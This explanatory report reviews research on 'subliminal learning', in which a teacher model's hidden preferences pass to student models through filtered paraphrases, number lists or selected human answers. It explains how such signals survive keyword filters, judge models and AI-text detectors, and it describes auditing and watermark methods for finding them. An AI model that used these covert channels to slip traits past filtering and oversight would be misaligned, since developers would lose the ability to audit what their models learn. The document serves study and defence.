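Lists of numbers are rare in public writing, so paraphrases are a more relevant test. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and then to paraphrase sentences faithfully. Some sentences had nothing to do with animals. Others were hostile to the animal it had been told to love, for example calling dolphins "vicious bullies". A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers kept only those scoring above 0.95 out of 1. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these.

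The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the student named the animal than a control student did. The control student learned from paraphrases by a teacher with no favourite animal.

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences attacking the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | not tested |
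| Wolf | +2.1 | not tested |

After training on thousands of texts attacking dolphins, the student named the dolphin as its favourite animal just over half the time. The frequent mentions of dolphins can't explain this, since the control student was trained on reworded versions of the same texts and named the dolphin 34% of the time, compared with 32% before training.

This is the closest experiment to AI-edited text, because the model supplied only the wording. But it is quite artificial, because the teacher's hidden instruction was to fill its answers with love for the animal. The effect was also weak or absent for three of the five animals. Gisler and colleagues can't fully rule out small differences in meaning. Another model rejected about 2% of the paraphrases it checked, and people examined only the ones it had flagged.

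Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, found that prose can also carry a trait between model families. They told Gemma 3 12B to answer everyday requests briefly while expressing a love of Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan. They removed answers that matched any of about a hundred word patterns for each subject. GPT-5-mini, told what to look for, then rated each remaining answer three times, and they discarded any answer that received a rating above zero. Models from the Qwen and OLMo families still developed the preference after training on the remaining answers.

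The remaining text still carried some meaning, however. The Catholic teacher gave "A thorny crown" as a metaphor for how homework can make a student feel, and the teacher with a preference for New York repeatedly recommended public transport as a solution to climate change. Some students picked up a related preference instead. Teachers with a preference for Stalin produced students with a preference for Lenin, and a more strictly filtered set of Catholic texts produced a preference for Eastern Orthodoxy. These results are consistent with students learning from faint hints about a subject.

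*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and language models can often find such hints by reading the data, and its results support this explanation. If so, the process may have little in common with the transfer through numbers. It could matter more for public writing, though, because all models have much the same associations between words, even if they don't share a starting point.

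Students trained on numbers generated by a teacher model can also acquire a trait similar to the teacher's instead of the same one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that students often acquired a related preference, sometimes more strongly than they acquired the teacher's own. A student's trait therefore doesn't reliably show exactly which trait its teacher had.

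### Whether the effect is an artefact

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect seen in the number experiments overall, but found it much stronger for some traits than for others and almost absent in one of the models tested.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) raised a more fundamental doubt in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, concluding that the effect was produced by LoRA, a very common fine-tuning method that takes relatively little compute. LoRA leaves a model's parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them. The rank of this addition limits how many independent directions it can change. Transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters.

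Feng and colleagues showed that this conclusion was wrong. Nief's team had used the same learning rate, the size of each training step, for every rank, but low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each rank, transfer no longer peaked at the middle ranks and was strongest at the lowest. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a rank 1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its parameters trained. With 500,000 lists, however, the fully trained student also acquired a strong preference for cats. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer without LoRA.

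Adding new lists strengthened the student's preference far more than repeating old ones. At higher ranks, a student trained on the same 10,000 lists 40 times had a weaker preference than one trained on 25,800 lists twice. One possible reason is that a student can memorise a small set of lists, but becoming like the teacher is a simpler way to fit a large set. Feng and colleagues report each result at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so their percentages show what can happen under favourable settings.

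Nief and colleagues' other finding, that transfer depends on context, has held up better. They trained one student with the standard instruction that gives a Qwen model its name and maker. When tested with the same instruction, the student named the wolf 50% of the time, compared with about 9% before training. Without the instruction, it did so only 13% of the time. Testing a student in a different context from its training could therefore miss a trait it has acquired.

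### Finding a trait without knowing what it is

Testing a student model for a specific trait, such as a love of owls, requires already suspecting that trait. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents STIFLE, a method that works without a suspected trait. The method relies on the assumption that a teacher model's trait affects all its text to much the same degree, while the skills a student learns vary with the task.

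An auditor collects several sets of text from one teacher, each for a different task, and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same model on each set. Every copy's parameters change in a slightly different way. If $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change and *S* is a matrix of how the changes vary between tasks, the method estimates the direction of the trait as

$$\hat{u}=\frac{S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}\rVert}.$$

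In the simplest case, this divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose learning a skill produces an average change of 10 with a variance of 25, and the trait produces an average change of 2 with a variance of 0.04. The skill gets a weight of 10/25, or 0.4, and the trait gets 2/0.04, or 50. The trait dominates the estimate because the change it produces varies so little, even though that change is five times smaller on average.

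Egan and colleagues tested this on ten tasks, including number lists, lists of names, computer code and news summaries. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine. Removing that direction from a student eliminated its preference for the animal without making it worse at the task. When they pushed a student much further in that direction, it began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so an auditor could discover the trait this way. The student also named the animal when asked for its least favourite, so the method can reveal the subject of a preference without showing whether the preference is for or against it.

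The method always returns some direction, even if there is no trait to find, so someone has to interpret the result. It would also miss a trait that appears in only some of the teacher's text. All the tests used one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and animal preferences that came from the same kind of hidden instruction.

The main obstacle to auditing public writing is that the auditor needs several sets of text from a single known teacher. A company that generates its own training data has these sets, but a web archive mixes the output of many models, and attribution tools make too many errors to separate it reliably by model.

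Two other methods might need less information. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a "weight lens" that identified the trait of nearly every student from that one student's parameters. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) calculated how each training text would change a student's parameters and found that these changes were correlated with the direction of the teacher's trait. This could become a way to check data before training, but it cannot yet find a trait whose direction is unknown.

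### What carries over to public collections

In nearly all these experiments, every training text came from one teacher model with one trait. On the web, a single model's share is far smaller. If models influenced 24% of pages, as one estimate for August 2026 suggests, and one model accounted for a quarter of those, that model would have influenced 6% of all pages.

The few tests of dilution suggest that it weakens the transfer of traits. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2026) found that mixing data from several teachers with different traits mostly suppressed the transfer. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) found that replacing 5% to 20% of the teacher's text with text from an unbiased model weakened the transfer. It also found that having the unbiased model reword the teacher's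 answers reduced the student's preference from 34% to between 5% and 11%. Even in the most diluted mixture, the biased teacher supplied 80% of the text. Nobody appears to have tested a mixture in which it supplied 6% and people wrote most of the rest.

No one seems to have tested the effect of human editing either. The result for rewording by a model makes it likely that heavy editing weakens the signal, but people edit differently from models, and many leave much of a draft's wording in place. Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect in number lists to the roughly 5% to 18% of tokens at which teachers with different traits would choose different continuations. An editor who doesn't know which tokens these are would remove some by chance and leave others. However, each choice depends on the words before it, so changing one word might also weaken the signal in the words that follow.

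Another major difference is that a new model trained from scratch starts with random parameters, so it doesn't share a starting point with the models that wrote the web pages. Tang and colleagues also found that small models acquired little from number lists early in their initial training, and much more later. The risk of subliminal transfer is probably greatest when a company fine-tunes a model on text from that model or a close relative, which is different from collecting public pages.

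Scale could instead strengthen transfer. Feng and colleagues found that transfer was stronger with more distinct texts, and a popular model may have written many millions of public pages. But their data came from one teacher, and a small share of a huge collection may not have the same effect as a smaller set containing only that teacher's text.

Mixing is also less likely to remove traits that many models share. A love of owls in one model's text and a love of wolves in another's pull a student in different directions. But Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT all made people's political paragraphs sound more confident and optimistic, and shared traits like these would add up in a mixed collection. They are also visible in the text, so a new model could learn them by imitation. Traits in public writing seem more likely to spread this way than through subliminal learning. Gisler and colleagues likewise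 expect open expressions of a trait to cause more transfer in realistic data.

### Why an AI label says little about a trait

In the paraphrase experiment, the teacher with a preference for dolphins and the teacher with no preference were both GPT-4.1 nano. A perfect detector of AI-written text would flag every paraphrase from both, so its flags would not help identify which paraphrases would change a student's preference.

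The difference between two such teachers is also likely to be tiny in any one text. Suppose the total variation distance between their paraphrases is 0.02. If a single paraphrase is equally likely to come from either teacher, the best possible classifier would identify the teacher correctly only 51% of the time. By the counting argument for several texts from one source, about 20,000 independent paraphrases would be enough to reduce the chance of a mistake to about 2%. An analyst would also need to know what to count, which requires samples from the same model with and without the trait. A student can learn from a weak signal because it trains on thousands of texts, while a reader or a detector judges them one at a time.

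A text that the detector misses can still carry a signal that passes on a trait. Pangram classified the edited apology as human, although the letter kept about two-thirds of the model's words. If those words carried such a signal, some of it probably survived the editing, but nobody has tested this.

This limits what a developer can achieve by removing flagged texts before training. In the earlier example of heavy editing, 20% of a collection was AI-influenced and the detector caught 45.5% of those texts. Removing every flagged text would only lower the AI-influenced share to about 12%.

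Even text written entirely by people can pass on a model's trait if a model selected it. Feng and colleagues studied a method called logit-linear selection, which starts with pairs of existing answers to the same question, one of which people preferred. A model scores each pair twice, once normally and once under an instruction to love owls. The method keeps the pairs where the instruction most increases the model's preference for the answer people preferred. In several tests, a model trained on the selected pairs developed a preference for owls. Some of the pairs came from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where people wrote most of the answers. A detector would correctly label those answers human but miss the model's influence, which came from the selection and not the wording.

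### Watermarks that survive training

A watermark can provide evidence that a model was trained on another model's text. A model trained on watermarked text may pick up a weaker form of the original model's preference for "green" tokens. Researchers call this radioactivity, by analogy with a tracer that can still be measured after passing through something else.

Someone who has the watermark's list of green tokens can test whether a student model has inherited the watermark by counting those tokens in the student's output or next-token predictions. If half of all tokens would be green by chance, and 51% of 100,000 independent tokens from the student are green, the standard error is about 0.16 percentage points and the excess is more than six standard errors. An excess this small could not be detected in a single short text.

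*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez et al., 2024) tested whether training on watermarked text can be detected in models fine-tuned to follow instructions. When a model's parameters were public, the test detected this training even if only 5% of the training text was watermarked. If the model had not been trained on any watermarked text, the probability of such a strong result would have been below one in 100,000.

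Such a test needs no record of the student's training data, but it works only if the teacher's developer added a watermark and the tester has the key. A negative result doesn't show that the student was trained only on human writing, because paraphrasing the teacher's text before training can remove its watermark, and much public AI text never had a known one.

A positive watermark result indicates that the student was trained partly on the marked model's text, but not that it acquired any of that model's traits. If the two models share an unusual opinion, the watermark makes it more plausible that the student learned it from the marked text, though it could have learned it from other text. To establish the source, researchers would have to train a second student without the marked text and see whether it held the same opinion.
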